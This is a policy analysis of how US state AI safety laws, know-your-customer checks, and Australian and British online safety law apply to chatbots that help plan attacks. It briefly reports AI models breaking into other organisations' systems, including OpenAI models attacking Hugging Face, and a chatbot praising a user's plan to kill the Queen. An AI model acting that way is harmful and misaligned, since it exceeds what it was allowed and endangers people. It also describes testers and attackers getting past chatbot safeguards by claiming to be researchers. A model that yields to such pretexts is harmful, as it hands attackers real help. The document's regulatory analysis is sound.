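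| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

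The clock on New York's 72-hour reporting deadline may start later than the clock on California's 15-day deadline. New York's starts when the company determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company may need weeks to determine that. In Illinois, developers report incidents to the attorney general and the state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and have 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

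These differences are unlikely to change the outcome of the invented case. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) lists the same kinds of critical safety incident for New York as for California, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes all three laws as "substantially harmonized". A faster reporting deadline would not help, because nobody would have to report the attack. The Illinois audit would probably not help either, because it checks whether a company complies with a law about catastrophic risk. A company that had never tested for conventional attacks could pass.

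New York can adapt its rules without waiting for its legislature. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules, and its tasks include updating definitions as technology and standards develop, according to KPMG. That power probably doesn't extend to a different kind of harm. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year which models and developers SB 53 should cover, but the law doesn't require it to reconsider what counts as a catastrophe.

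### Why the threshold is so high

California's legislature first tried a stricter law, SB 1047, which it passed in 2024. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling "critical harm" and required yearly outside audits, according to LegiPlex. It would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down promptly.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a risky setting.

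The first objection applies equally to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later and which also covers only the largest models. SB 53 differed in the burden it placed on companies. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, Newsom convened a group of experts after the veto who recommended transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and SB 53 enacted those recommendations. A California Assembly analysis shows that an earlier version would have required audits from 2030 and set the threshold at more than 100 casualties. The final text lowered the threshold to more than 50 and dropped the audits. SB 1047 would not have covered the invented attack either, because it defined critical harm as mass casualties or comparably grave damage.

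A high threshold is easier to apply, because a company can count casualties and check a short list of causes, whereas developers under the EU's rules have to argue about whether a risk is "specific to" advanced capabilities. A high threshold also keeps the number of reports manageable. If a country had 15,000 murders a year and one killer in ten had asked a chatbot something relevant, a rule covering every such death would produce 1,500 reports a year, about four a day. Officials might overlook the one that revealed a new danger from pathogens.

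Cost is another reason to limit these laws to catastrophic harm. SB 53's preamble says the law should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and a start-up could hardly afford a team to assess every way a customer might hurt someone. A state also cannot wait for an engineered epidemic and then learn from it. Developers have to assess the risk of the rarest and worst outcomes in advance, so it is reasonable to concentrate expensive assessments there.

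Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, objects that attention goes to rare catastrophes while attacks are already happening. The organisation's tracker supports him on the facts, with about 70 linked deaths across more than 30 cases, or roughly two per case. An attack on that scale would fall far below California's threshold, even if its cause were one the law lists.

The objection is much stronger against the reporting rule than against the safety frameworks, which deal with disasters that must not happen even once. Incident reports become useful as they accumulate. In aviation, for example, investigators learn from many small failures before a large one happens. A rule that usually requires reports only after more than 50 casualties will seldom produce any to learn from. SB 53 largely uses the same definition for both duties, although they serve different purposes.

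The argument that reporting would burden developers is also weak here. California's reporting form has to cover only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI could fill that in after an attack without taking biologists off their other work. The size tests already exempt small developers, so lowering the casualty threshold would not burden them. A state could avoid receiving too many murder reports by covering only attacks that kill, say, three or more people in a public place, and only when the company has reason to think its model helped with the planning. No one would have to prove a political motive.

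### What California has learned so far

No public incident report made under SB 53 concerns terrorism or violence. This is weak evidence of how often chatbots help attackers, because developers do not have to report conventional attacks and the public cannot see the reports that are filed, which state law exempts from records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), officials may share the reports with legislators and the governor, possibly with redactions. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year.

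The threshold has already drawn criticism over incidents unrelated to terrorism. When models from several companies broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, critics asked why Newsom had vetoed the broader bill. A spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", Mission Local reports. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen the law after its models attacked Hugging Face.

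In November the state published recommendations for doing so. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposed mandatory state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its successors without human input.

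The announcement focuses on escaped models and self-improving AI and does not mention terrorists. Wider incident reporting is still the obvious way to cover conventional attacks. An emergency shutdown would be a poor response to a single attacker who lies about his purpose, because it would cut off every other user too.

Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor and the legislature will decide what to adopt. Change may be slow, because California bills usually take effect the following January unless legislators use a faster route, such as an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Newsom signed two audit laws in 2026, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor. One creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and the other creates a register of auditors.

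### Whether federal law should override the states

Congress may take away states' power to lower their thresholds before any state does so. The White House has already tried to limit state AI laws with an executive order that relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. But a president cannot overturn a state law by executive order, because that takes a court ruling or an act of Congress.

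Supporters of a federal override of state laws usually argue that AI companies operate nationally and shouldn't face 50 sets of rules. From January 2027, for example, a developer could have to report the same incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California. So far, though, the differences are modest. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that the three laws have together created a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in those states anyway. Without a federal replacement, an override would remove the only American laws that require these incident reports.

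In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise. Their draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A week later Anthropic urged Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Sunil's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026).

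On 16 October Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft of an AI safety bill, which the company had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The harm threshold is close to California's, but the list of causes is shorter and omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

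Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess the companies and their models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours to report it. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

Safety advocates reacted angrily. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft "much weaker" than its main rival in Congress, Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act. He argued that the draft might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic had told Politico that its proposals were sensible. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company agreed within days to revise the bill.

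Anthropic's draft would also override some state AI laws, according to Bot Mutiny. For conventional terrorism, the scope of such an override matters more than the number of casualties. If Congress overrode only state rules on catastrophic risk, Illinois could still require a report when a chatbot helps someone plan a shooting. If Congress overrode all state regulation of frontier developers, Illinois could not require that report, and a federal law limited to biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would not replace the requirement. Congress could model the narrower override on SB 53, which overrides city and county rules only where they specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

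## Know-your-customer checks on cloud renters and AI users

None of the three state laws requires AI companies to identify their customers. Banks have had to do so for decades, and researchers and governments have proposed applying the rule to AI. A know-your-customer check could apply to people who rent computing power, to everyone who uses a chatbot, or only to professionals who want a model's riskier functions. These proposals often go by the same name, but they would catch different people and place very different burdens on everyone else.

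### How the rule works in finance

Under American law, banks and other financial businesses must identify each new customer, verify their identity and keep a record. The *User Agreement* (2025) of Gemini, a cryptocurrency exchange unrelated to Google's chatbot, sets out what this means for customers. The exchange asks for a name, address and date of birth, and may have another company confirm them. It cannot serve people under American sanctions. It can also run a background check, ask where a customer's money came from, and suspend the accounts of a suspect's whole household while it investigates. It keeps transaction records for at least seven years and reports suspicious activity.

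Each step has a rough counterpart in AI:

| Step | At a bank | At an AI or cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Ask for name, address and date of birth | Ask for the same, and record payment details and internet addresses |
| Verify | Check a document or database | Check a document, or settle for a phone number or bank card |
| Screen | Compare the name with sanctions lists | Do the same |
| Look harder at risky customers | Ask about the business and the source of the money | Ask what the customer wants the model or server for, and who can confirm it |
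| Keep records | Store transactions for years | Store identity and login records, and perhaps conversations |
| Report suspicion | Tell the government's financial intelligence unit, but not the customer | Tell the police, since no equivalent office handles AI |

American AI companies already have to obey sanctions law, but a company that doesn't verify names can screen only the name a user typed. Even perfect screening would miss most lone attackers, because sanctions lists contain groups and people governments already know about.

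Financial controls have a poor record with such attackers too, because someone who plans an attack without a group's money spends little, and mostly on ordinary things. A plotter's bank can see that he hired a van, but a chatbot company may have a record of why he wanted it. The company gets this advantage from reading his conversations, so it doesn't need to know his name.

### Blazakis on terrorist money

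The closest study of how AI companies handle terrorist financing is Jason Blazakis's *Terrorist Financing in the Age of Large Language Models*, published in February 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. It compares the published policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI relied on broad prohibitions, while Anthropic reserved the right to report users to the authorities if they try to get round its controls.

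Blazakis found Google's policy the most detailed, citing American banking laws and a promise to "take all the necessary steps to prohibit fraudulent transactions". The same promise appears word for word in the user agreement of Gemini, a cryptocurrency exchange, so he probably confused it with Google's AI model of the same name. That removes the main support for ranking Google first and makes the study weak evidence that any AI company has adopted banking-style checks.

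Blazakis also asked each company's chatbot for Hamas fundraising material and, supposedly for a novel, how to launder drug money through local businesses. All three chatbots refused both requests. He calls this a basic test and points out that real fundraisers would pose as a humanitarian charity. Banking-style checks could work better against a false charity than against a lone attacker, because a charity should have directors, a registration and a bank account that somebody can look up.

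His recommendations still don't include identity checks on AI users. He wants regulators to require regular attempts to defeat the models' safeguards, standard reports of suspected AI-enabled financial crime, and channels between technology companies and financial intelligence units. Those measures would supply the reporting step that AI lacks. He describes them as preparatory because there are still few confirmed public cases of terrorists using AI directly to raise or move money.

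### Renters of large computing capacity

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in October 2023 that cloud companies run know-your-customer checks. They wanted the US government and the industry to agree on a level of computing power that only developers of the most advanced models would need, and to adjust it as technology changed. Cloud companies would verify customers above that level, keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim argued that cloud access is easier to control than chips, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time but a chip maker can't take back a chip it has sold. They were concerned about who trains powerful models, including foreign companies that rent chips export controls stop them from buying.

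The Commerce Department was already working on cloud checks for another reason, to counter foreign hackers. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed on 29 January 2024, describes foreign hackers who rent American servers, carry out an attack and move to new servers before investigators can identify them. The proposal rested on two executive orders, signed by Donald Trump in January 2021 and Joe Biden in October 2023. Both drew on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency.

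Because of this legal basis, cloud companies would have collected every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, but would have had to verify the identities of foreigners only. If an American had given a false American name and address, the company would have had no duty to verify him unless it noticed that something was wrong.

Each provider could have designed its own checks on foreign customers, as long as they supported a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. The checks would have covered anyone who controlled a corporate customer or owned at least 25% of it. Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used. If a foreign reseller failed to run equivalent checks, the American provider would have had 30 days to end the relationship. Providers would also have had to report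 foreigners who trained large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. Violations could have led to civil or criminal penalties.

Business groups objected to such checks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called them costly, especially for small businesses, and "ineffective at reducing abuse" of cloud services at scale. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, supported the goal but predicted that the measures wouldn't work. Others warned that honest AI developers would move to foreign providers, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*.

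The complaint about small businesses is hard to assess because the department estimated that the rule would affect anywhere from 25 to 1,837 companies. It reached the upper figure by counting every telecommunications reseller in the country, though it expected that most of them would not be affected. The complaint about effectiveness is stronger, because hackers who steal data can also steal or buy an identity, as some commenters on an earlier version pointed out.

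President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the rule's reports on AI training and checks by foreign resellers. The department could still finish the rest under the 2021 order, which remains in force, but AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill.

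The department has since imposed a customer check with a different target. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires overseas data centres that use advanced American chips to investigate who owns their customers. The data centres need a licence to supply large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, so a server with eight H100s would reach about 1% of the threshold.

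Thresholds of this kind suit export control because training an advanced model takes enormous computing power. Running a finished model takes very little. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces, so a model with 70 billion parameters would need about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations to write a million tokens, far more text than most plotters would read. California's threshold for a frontier developer, 10²⁶ operations, is about 700 million times higher. Any threshold low enough to catch a plotter using a finished model would also catch ordinary businesses.

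Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism would place the duty on inference providers, which he argues are well placed to carry out proportionate checks on customers who run models without safeguards at scale. This is a better target than raw computing power, because the provider knows which model it is running and a business that offers an unrestricted chatbot to the public can serve thousands of people. The provider could ask who owns the business, whether it monitors its users and what it does about threats. A duty limited to use at scale would still not cover an individual running a single copy. A cloud company that rents out a bare server also may not know which model is on it.

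*Algorithms of Evasion*, Arnold's May 2026 study of how states could use AI to finance weapons programmes, similarly recommends "compute-KYC" and "know-your-API" standards. An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests directly to a model. Checking API customers matters because one customer may pass on requests from many people unknown to the AI company.

### Users of chatbots and programming interfaces

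China has gone furthest in identifying ordinary users. Since January 2023, its rules on AI-generated content have required providers to verify users' identities, for example through a mobile number or identity card, before letting them publish. A phone number is often enough because Chinese telephone companies must verify the identity of anyone who buys one. The same check would not establish a user's identity in a country where people can buy prepaid SIM cards anonymously for cash.

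The Chinese system makes it easy to connect an account to a person, and the government can use that against dissidents as readily as against terrorists. The rules apply only to services inside China, so a Chinese company does not have to ask a customer in Nigeria for the same proof of identity. They therefore offer little protection against Boko Haram's use of DeepSeek.

American companies have introduced narrower checks of their own. Since 2025 OpenAI has required some organisations to provide a representative's government identity document before using its most advanced models through the API. One document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which slows down anyone trying to open a series of accounts. ChatGPT users whom OpenAI's software classifies as minors can prove their age with a selfie or a document. In 2026 Anthropic began asking some Claude users for photo identification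 and a live selfie.

An age check and an identity check can look the same to the user, but they serve different purposes. A company that only wants to keep children out can delete a user's document once it has confirmed that they are over 18. It must keep information that identifies users if it also wants to recognise a banned user a year later.

### What known plots suggest

Someone who has never come to the attention of the police can pass a customer check under his real name. Matthew Livelsberger, a serving American special forces soldier, asked ChatGPT about explosives before a Tesla Cybertruck blew up outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025. He had rented the truck in his own name through Turo, a car-sharing company, which said he had no criminal background that would have identified him as a threat. An AI company checking its customers would have had no better reason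 than Turo to reject him. A check on Jaswant Singh Chail, who planned to kill the Queen, would have shown a 19-year-old with a valid name.

Identity checks are more useful against banned users who return. The attacker at Tumbler Ridge opened a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned the first, and OpenAI found it only after police released the attacker's name. If OpenAI had verified the user's identity for both accounts, it could have refused the second. This is the clearest known case in which an identity check might have limited what an attacker could do on a closed service, though the attacker could still have gone to another company.

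Boko Haram's units would have been harder to stop with identity checks, because a contact abroad with a clean record and a genuine passport could have opened their accounts. A company might notice one person paying for a group of accounts, or one account being used in distant countries. If it did, a verified name would lead investigators to the contact, who may be easier to arrest than a fighter in a camp.

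There is less evidence that identity checks would help police trace users. In most public cases, police learned about the chatbot from a phone or computer seized from a suspect they had already identified. A verified name would be useful earlier, when a company has alarming messages from an account and doesn't know whose it is. Police can often identify the person from an internet address and a payment record anyway, but getting a name from an internet provider or a bank takes time they may not have.

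Deterrence is even harder to observe, because someone who gives up at the sign-up page leaves no case to study. The Boko Haram units described in the interviews abandoned platforms that had become risky to use, which suggests that exposure worried them, but they moved to other chatbots rather than giving up AI. An identity check at one company may therefore do little more than push a determined group to another company.

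### Professionals who need riskier functions

AI companies have also begun to use identity to decide what a customer may do. In 2025 OpenAI announced special access for vetted life-science institutions, whose researchers would have fewer biology requests refused. In February 2026 it introduced a similar programme for cybersecurity, where defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers. Users prove their identity, and for the most sensitive functions an employer may have to confirm their work. The company then relaxes some filters for the account, but continues to monitor it and can withdraw access.

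This design requires documents from the fewest people and gives them something in return. It is also better than relying on a user's stated purpose. In Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, models helped far more often when a user merely claimed to be a researcher, and a verified laboratory address is at least some evidence for that claim. The company can then be stricter with unverified users without cutting off the scientists who most need answers.

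However, checking credentials can't reveal a person's intentions. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an American government biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins would have qualified for almost any programme of this kind, and Livelsberger might have qualified for one aimed at the military. Companies therefore need to keep monitoring verified accounts, and should withhold some information even from verified users.

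Tiered access also works best when a dangerous function is easy to separate from ordinary use. Few people need help altering a pathogen, so a company can check users before providing it. Planning a conventional attack draws on maps, timetables, vehicle hire and opening hours, which no company could reserve for professionals.

### Costs, and ways to reduce them

The most serious drawback of checking every user's identity is that people would stop asking chatbots about sensitive matters. A teenager who thinks he may be gay, a woman planning to leave a violent husband and an employee who suspects fraud may confide in a chatbot because it doesn't know who they are. American courts also protect anonymous speech. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, but a law requiring every adult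 to show identification before asking a chatbot about politics would be much harder to defend.

Hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of identity, and others have documents that foreign verification software doesn't recognise. If a service with 500 million users checked them all and wrongly rejected even 1%, five million people would lose access. The Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to offer redress to legitimate customers who failed verification, but a company offering a free chatbot would have little commercial reason to handle millions of appeals.

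Stored identity documents attract thieves. In October 2025 the messaging platform Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into a contractor's system and may have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. A similar theft from an AI company would be more damaging, because the thief could match a passport to its owner's private conversations.

Criminals can borrow, buy or fake an identity. Blazakis reports that fraudsters have used AI-generated faces and voices to try to defeat remote checks at financial technology companies, and Arnold urges banks to strengthen their own checks against deepfakes. Resellers also weaken the system, because the AI company may verify the reseller but never see the reseller's customer. Anyone unwilling to show an identity document can use a foreign service or download an open-weight model.

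Some of these costs also fall more heavily on small companies. OpenAI can pay a specialist to check passports in many countries, while a small competitor might have to leave the market or hand its customers over to a larger company. Curl and Rozenshtein advise legislators to consider how a rule affects the concentration of power.

Supporters of checks can propose limiting them to users above a risk threshold, which is a good reply to several of these objections. A company could ask for identification when someone wants restricted functions, sends very large numbers of requests through the API, or returns after a ban for violence. If one user in 10,000 met any of these conditions, a service with 500 million users would check 50,000 people. Most people could still use the service anonymously, and a thief could steal far less identification data.

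A separate verification company could reduce the risk further. It would examine the document, delete the image and give the AI company only a code unique to that person. The AI company could then recognise a banned user without knowing his name, and the police could obtain the name from the verifier with a court order. But anyone able to link the code to the name becomes a target for attackers, and the extra step would cause delay in an emergency.

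Checking identity only when a user crosses a risk threshold can tip him off. If a chatbot demands a passport immediately after he asks about explosives, he learns that the company has noticed him and may leave. Banks must keep suspicion reports secret for a similar reason, so that customers don't destroy evidence or move their money. If a user's messages already suggest that he is planning violence, the company should have a person review them at once. Asking for identification is more useful when someone tries to open a new account after a ban, because he already knows that the company is watching.

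Checks may still stop impulsive or technically unskilled attackers, even if an organised group would get round them in an hour by switching to a foreign or private service. But that benefit is uncertain, and universal checks would definitely be a burden, so counter-terrorism alone doesn't justify making every chatbot user prove their identity. It does justify checks on people returning after a ban for violence and on those who want functions that could help cause mass casualties.

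### The invented case

If the chatbot company had verified everyone at sign-up, the man would have passed under his own name and had the same three weeks of conversations. Staff would have known who he was when they banned him, but nobody outside the company would have, because an identity check does not oblige a company to report anyone. The check would also have made the ban harder to evade, but he never tried to come back.

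After the killings, the verified name would have let the company find his account on the day the police identified him. In the European version of the case, the company could then have reported the deaths promptly.

Tiered access, in which a company gives fuller answers only to verified researchers, would have affected him sooner. He got help by claiming to be a researcher, and a company with this system could have ignored the claim. He would then have needed an accomplice at a university, a stolen account or another approach. How much this would have hampered him depends on what he asked, because it would have denied him technical detail about weapons but probably not information about the place he attacked.

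Almost none of the proposals would have covered the rented server. He was running a model rather than training one, so he would have fallen far below Egan and Heim's threshold. Hadley's checks cover large-scale use by customers of inference providers, but he had one copy on a server he managed himself. The Commerce Department's rule would have required an identity check only if he was a foreigner renting from an American provider, and he would have passed again. In that case, the rule's two-year records would have helped detectives find the server and whatever he had left on it.

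To stop the rental, the cloud company would have had to know about the ban. Companies could share codes identifying people banned over violence, much as GIFCT's members share the digital fingerprints of terrorist videos. But a novelist misjudged by one company could then lose access to chatbots, servers and perhaps his livelihood without a court considering his case. A shared list would therefore need a high standard of evidence, an expiry date and an independent appeal. If the evidence against the man who rented the server had met that standard, the company that banned him would also have had enough to call the police, who could have done more than refuse him a server.

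## Online safety law in Australia and Britain: duties for chatbots and model hosts

Online safety laws address content rather than customers' identities, by requiring websites and apps to protect their users from illegal or seriously harmful material. Australia has written binding rules for AI services and for sites that distribute models. Britain's law carries larger fines, but Parliament designed it mainly for things people post and share, and it is poorly suited to private conversations with chatbots.

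### Australia's standard

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can write binding rules for parts of the internet industry. In 2023 it rejected the industry's draft code for websites and apps because it thought the safeguards were too weak. It then wrote a replacement, the 2024 industry standard *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material)*. Parliament could have struck the standard down but did not do so by the deadline, and it took effect on 22 December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Online Safety Industry Standard 2024 under the Online Safety Act 2021*.

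The standard applies to services run from anywhere in the world, to the extent that they serve people in Australia. Its stated aims include managing the risk that Australians will "solicit", "generate" or come across the worst material. That wording suits chatbots, whose users ask them to create new material.

Class 1A, the most serious class, covers child sexual exploitation material, pro-terror material, and extreme crime and violence material. Pro-terror material urges or instructs people to commit a terrorist act, or praises one in a way that creates a substantial risk of imitation. Crime and violence material includes anything that "promotes, incites or instructs in matters of crime or violence" without justification. It moves from class 1B to class 1A if its impact is extreme, for example because it is very detailed or highly interactive.

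Instructions for an attack can therefore fall under the standard even if the attacker has no political cause. A chatbot company in Australia would not have to guess a user's motive, but it would still have to decide whether the user had a justification.

### Which AI services have the heaviest duties

All services under the standard must have policies against using them for class 1A or class 1B material. The heavier duties depend on the type of service.

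A high impact generative AI service is one that can produce such material and lacks adequate controls to prevent this. A fact sheet from the eSafety Commissioner (2024) lists as examples pornography generators and some "nudify" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. These services must act on material that breaks their rules, test their models for the risk of producing it and reduce the risks they find. The standard also sets rules on staffing, complaints, record-keeping and reports to the regulator.

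A company can stay out of the high impact category by building good safeguards, so the standard rewards prevention and spares most harmless services. But it does not specify how good the safeguards must be. GAO's covert testers got past the safeguards of all four chatbots they tried. All four might belong in the category if a persistent tester's success proves that controls are inadequate, but probably none does if refusing most dangerous requests is enough. A published test with a pass mark would settle this better than a legal dispute after an attack.

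The other type is a model distribution platform, which the fact sheet defines as a service that makes machine-learning models available and lets users upload them. This definition covers a large model host but not a developer that offers only its own open-weight model on its own website, because nobody else can upload models there. The duty therefore depends on whether users can upload models to a site, although a dangerous model is no safer on its developer's site.

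Developers that provide pre-trained models for other businesses to build into their own products fall into another category, as one of the standard's examples of an "enterprise" service. A small chatbot business and the developer whose model it uses can therefore have different duties over the same conversation. This makes sense if the chatbot business controls what its users see, but much less sense if only the developer can change the model's behaviour.

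### Fines, enforcement and Google's figures

A company that breaches the standard risks a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million. eSafety can also issue a formal warning or accept a binding promise to improve. In 2025 it warned a British-based company behind several popular nudify sites, and the company then blocked Australian users. The model host Hugging Face changed its terms in November 2025, after eSafety raised concerns that people were using models from the site to make child sexual abuse material. Anyone who uploads a model must now take steps to minimise the risk that others will use it to make such material or pro-terror material, and Hugging Face must act when it learns that an uploader hasn't done so.

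Both cases began with sexual images, and neither tested how the standard applies to a chatbot that helps someone plan an attack. The Hugging Face case shows that a regulator can impose a duty on a model host without banning open-weight models. But the duty is weakest for the most dangerous uploads, because an uploader who has deliberately removed a model's safeguards is unlikely to minimise the risk voluntarily.

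eSafety can also make companies answer questions. In March 2024 it required Google and five other technology companies to explain what they were doing about terrorist material. Google replied that between April 2023 and February 2024 it had received 258 complaints from users worldwide about suspected AI-generated terrorist or violent extremist material made with Gemini. It had received another 86 about suspected child abuse material. Google pointed out that these were users' reports and not confirmed violations.

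The figures are weak evidence about attack planning, because people may complain about a fake terrorist video they see, but a plotter who gets a useful answer will not report the chatbot. The more useful disclosure was that Google checked Gemini's output against known child abuse images but had no equivalent check for terrorist material. A regulator can follow up a specific gap like this, but could not tell from 258 complaints whether Gemini was becoming safer or more dangerous.

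### Which chatbots Britain's Act covers

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and to remove such content quickly when they learn of it. Terrorism content is among the Act's priorities. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

The Act mainly covers search services and "user-to-user" services, where people can encounter what others have uploaded or made. Ofcom explained how this applies to chatbots in an open letter in November 2024. A service is covered if users can share the chatbot's answers, or chatbots they have made, with other users. A chatbot that searches several websites can count as a search service. But if someone just talks to a model that answers from what it learned in training, the conversation may fall outside the Act.

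This gap became a political problem in January 2026, when people used Grok to make large numbers of sexual images of real people. In February the government promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots, and proposed to do it through an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. The law would then no longer distinguish between a bomb recipe that a chatbot learned in training and one it found on a website, which are equally dangerous.

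Extending the Act to all chatbots would still leave some of their harmful answers legal. The Act defines terrorism content by reference to existing terrorism offences, most of which assume that one person is communicating with another. Jonathan Hall examined this problem as reviewer of terrorism legislation.

### Hall's seven kinds of harm

In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (July 2025), Hall divided the possible terrorist harms from generative AI into seven categories and asked whether existing law was adequate for each.

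| Harm | Example | How far terrorism law applies |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda productivity | Translating a terrorist magazine in minutes | To a user who encourages terrorism or supports a banned group; rarely to the developer |
| Propaganda innovation | A deepfake of a dead attacker who talks to viewers | As above |
| Chatbot radicalisation | A chatbot that encourages a lonely user's violent ideas | Hardly at all to a private conversation |
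| Attack facilitation | Help with researching a target | Broadly, to anyone who intends an attack |
| Attack innovation | Help with a biological agent or a cyberattack | As for attack facilitation |
| Moderation evasion | Altering known propaganda so that filters miss it | To the propaganda, but not to evasion in itself |
| Social degradation | Disinformation that sets groups against one another | Not at all, if it only creates distrust |

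Hall thought the last of these might eventually have the greatest effect, but that its connection with any particular attack was too indirect for terrorism law. Chatbot radicalisation posed the hardest legal problem. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, points out that the "terrorist chatbot" Hall had in mind here is a patient, friendly program that draws someone towards violence, rather than a tool for planning attacks.

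### Why the law needs a human offender

Hall compares generative AI to a "wicked child", able to do harm but too young to be responsible for it. A court cannot convict a chatbot, and a person cannot conspire with one. Prosecutors must find a human whose conduct and state of mind match an offence, but nobody, including the developer and the user, knows exactly what a chatbot will say.

A chatbot might praise terrorists to a user and tell him to copy them. Publishing the same words to the public could be the offence of encouraging terrorism, but in what Hall calls a "closed loop" between user and chatbot, nobody has published anything. The user also commits no offence by urging the chatbot to attack somebody. Terrorism law does not cover the conversation unless he starts preparing an attack or obtains instructions for one.

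The developer is also hard to prosecute. A general law from 2007 makes it a crime to do something capable of encouraging or assisting an offence, but the developer hasn't assisted an offence if the conversation doesn't involve one. Even if the user commits an offence, prosecutors usually need a close link between the user and the developer. They must also prove that the developer intended to help or, for some offences, believed that the crime would happen. Training a model that a stranger later misuses rarely meets these requirements.

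Hall considered whether a developer might be liable for doing nothing after learning of the misuse. English law can require someone who accidentally starts a fire with a cigarette to do something about it. Hall doubted that courts would extend this duty to the maker of a program that produces words, any more than to the maker of a word processor. The comparison is fair for a developer that knows only that some of its users must be criminals, but less convincing for a company that runs its own chatbot and has read a particular user's plans, because word-processor makers don't normally see what their customers write.

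A person who uses AI with the intention of committing terrorism is guilty of preparing terrorism. Someone without that intention can still break the law by possessing information that is, by its nature, of practical use to a terrorist. Hall thinks this second offence could also cover possessing a model that somebody had specially adapted to give attack instructions.

Content counts as illegal under the Online Safety Act if possessing or viewing it is an offence, so instructions for making a bomb could qualify even in a private chat, but encouragement probably would not. Jaswant Singh Chail's chatbot "girlfriend", for example, told him that his plan to kill the Queen was "very wise". Even if ministers extended the Act to every chatbot, they could still leave that conversation largely unregulated unless Parliament also changed the offences or created a separate duty for chatbots.

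Under the Act's rule for bots, the state of mind that matters is that of whoever "may be assumed to control the bot". This works for an account that posts messages its owner has written, but not as well for a chatbot that composes its own replies. Hall found that Ofcom's draft guidance had not dealt with this difference.

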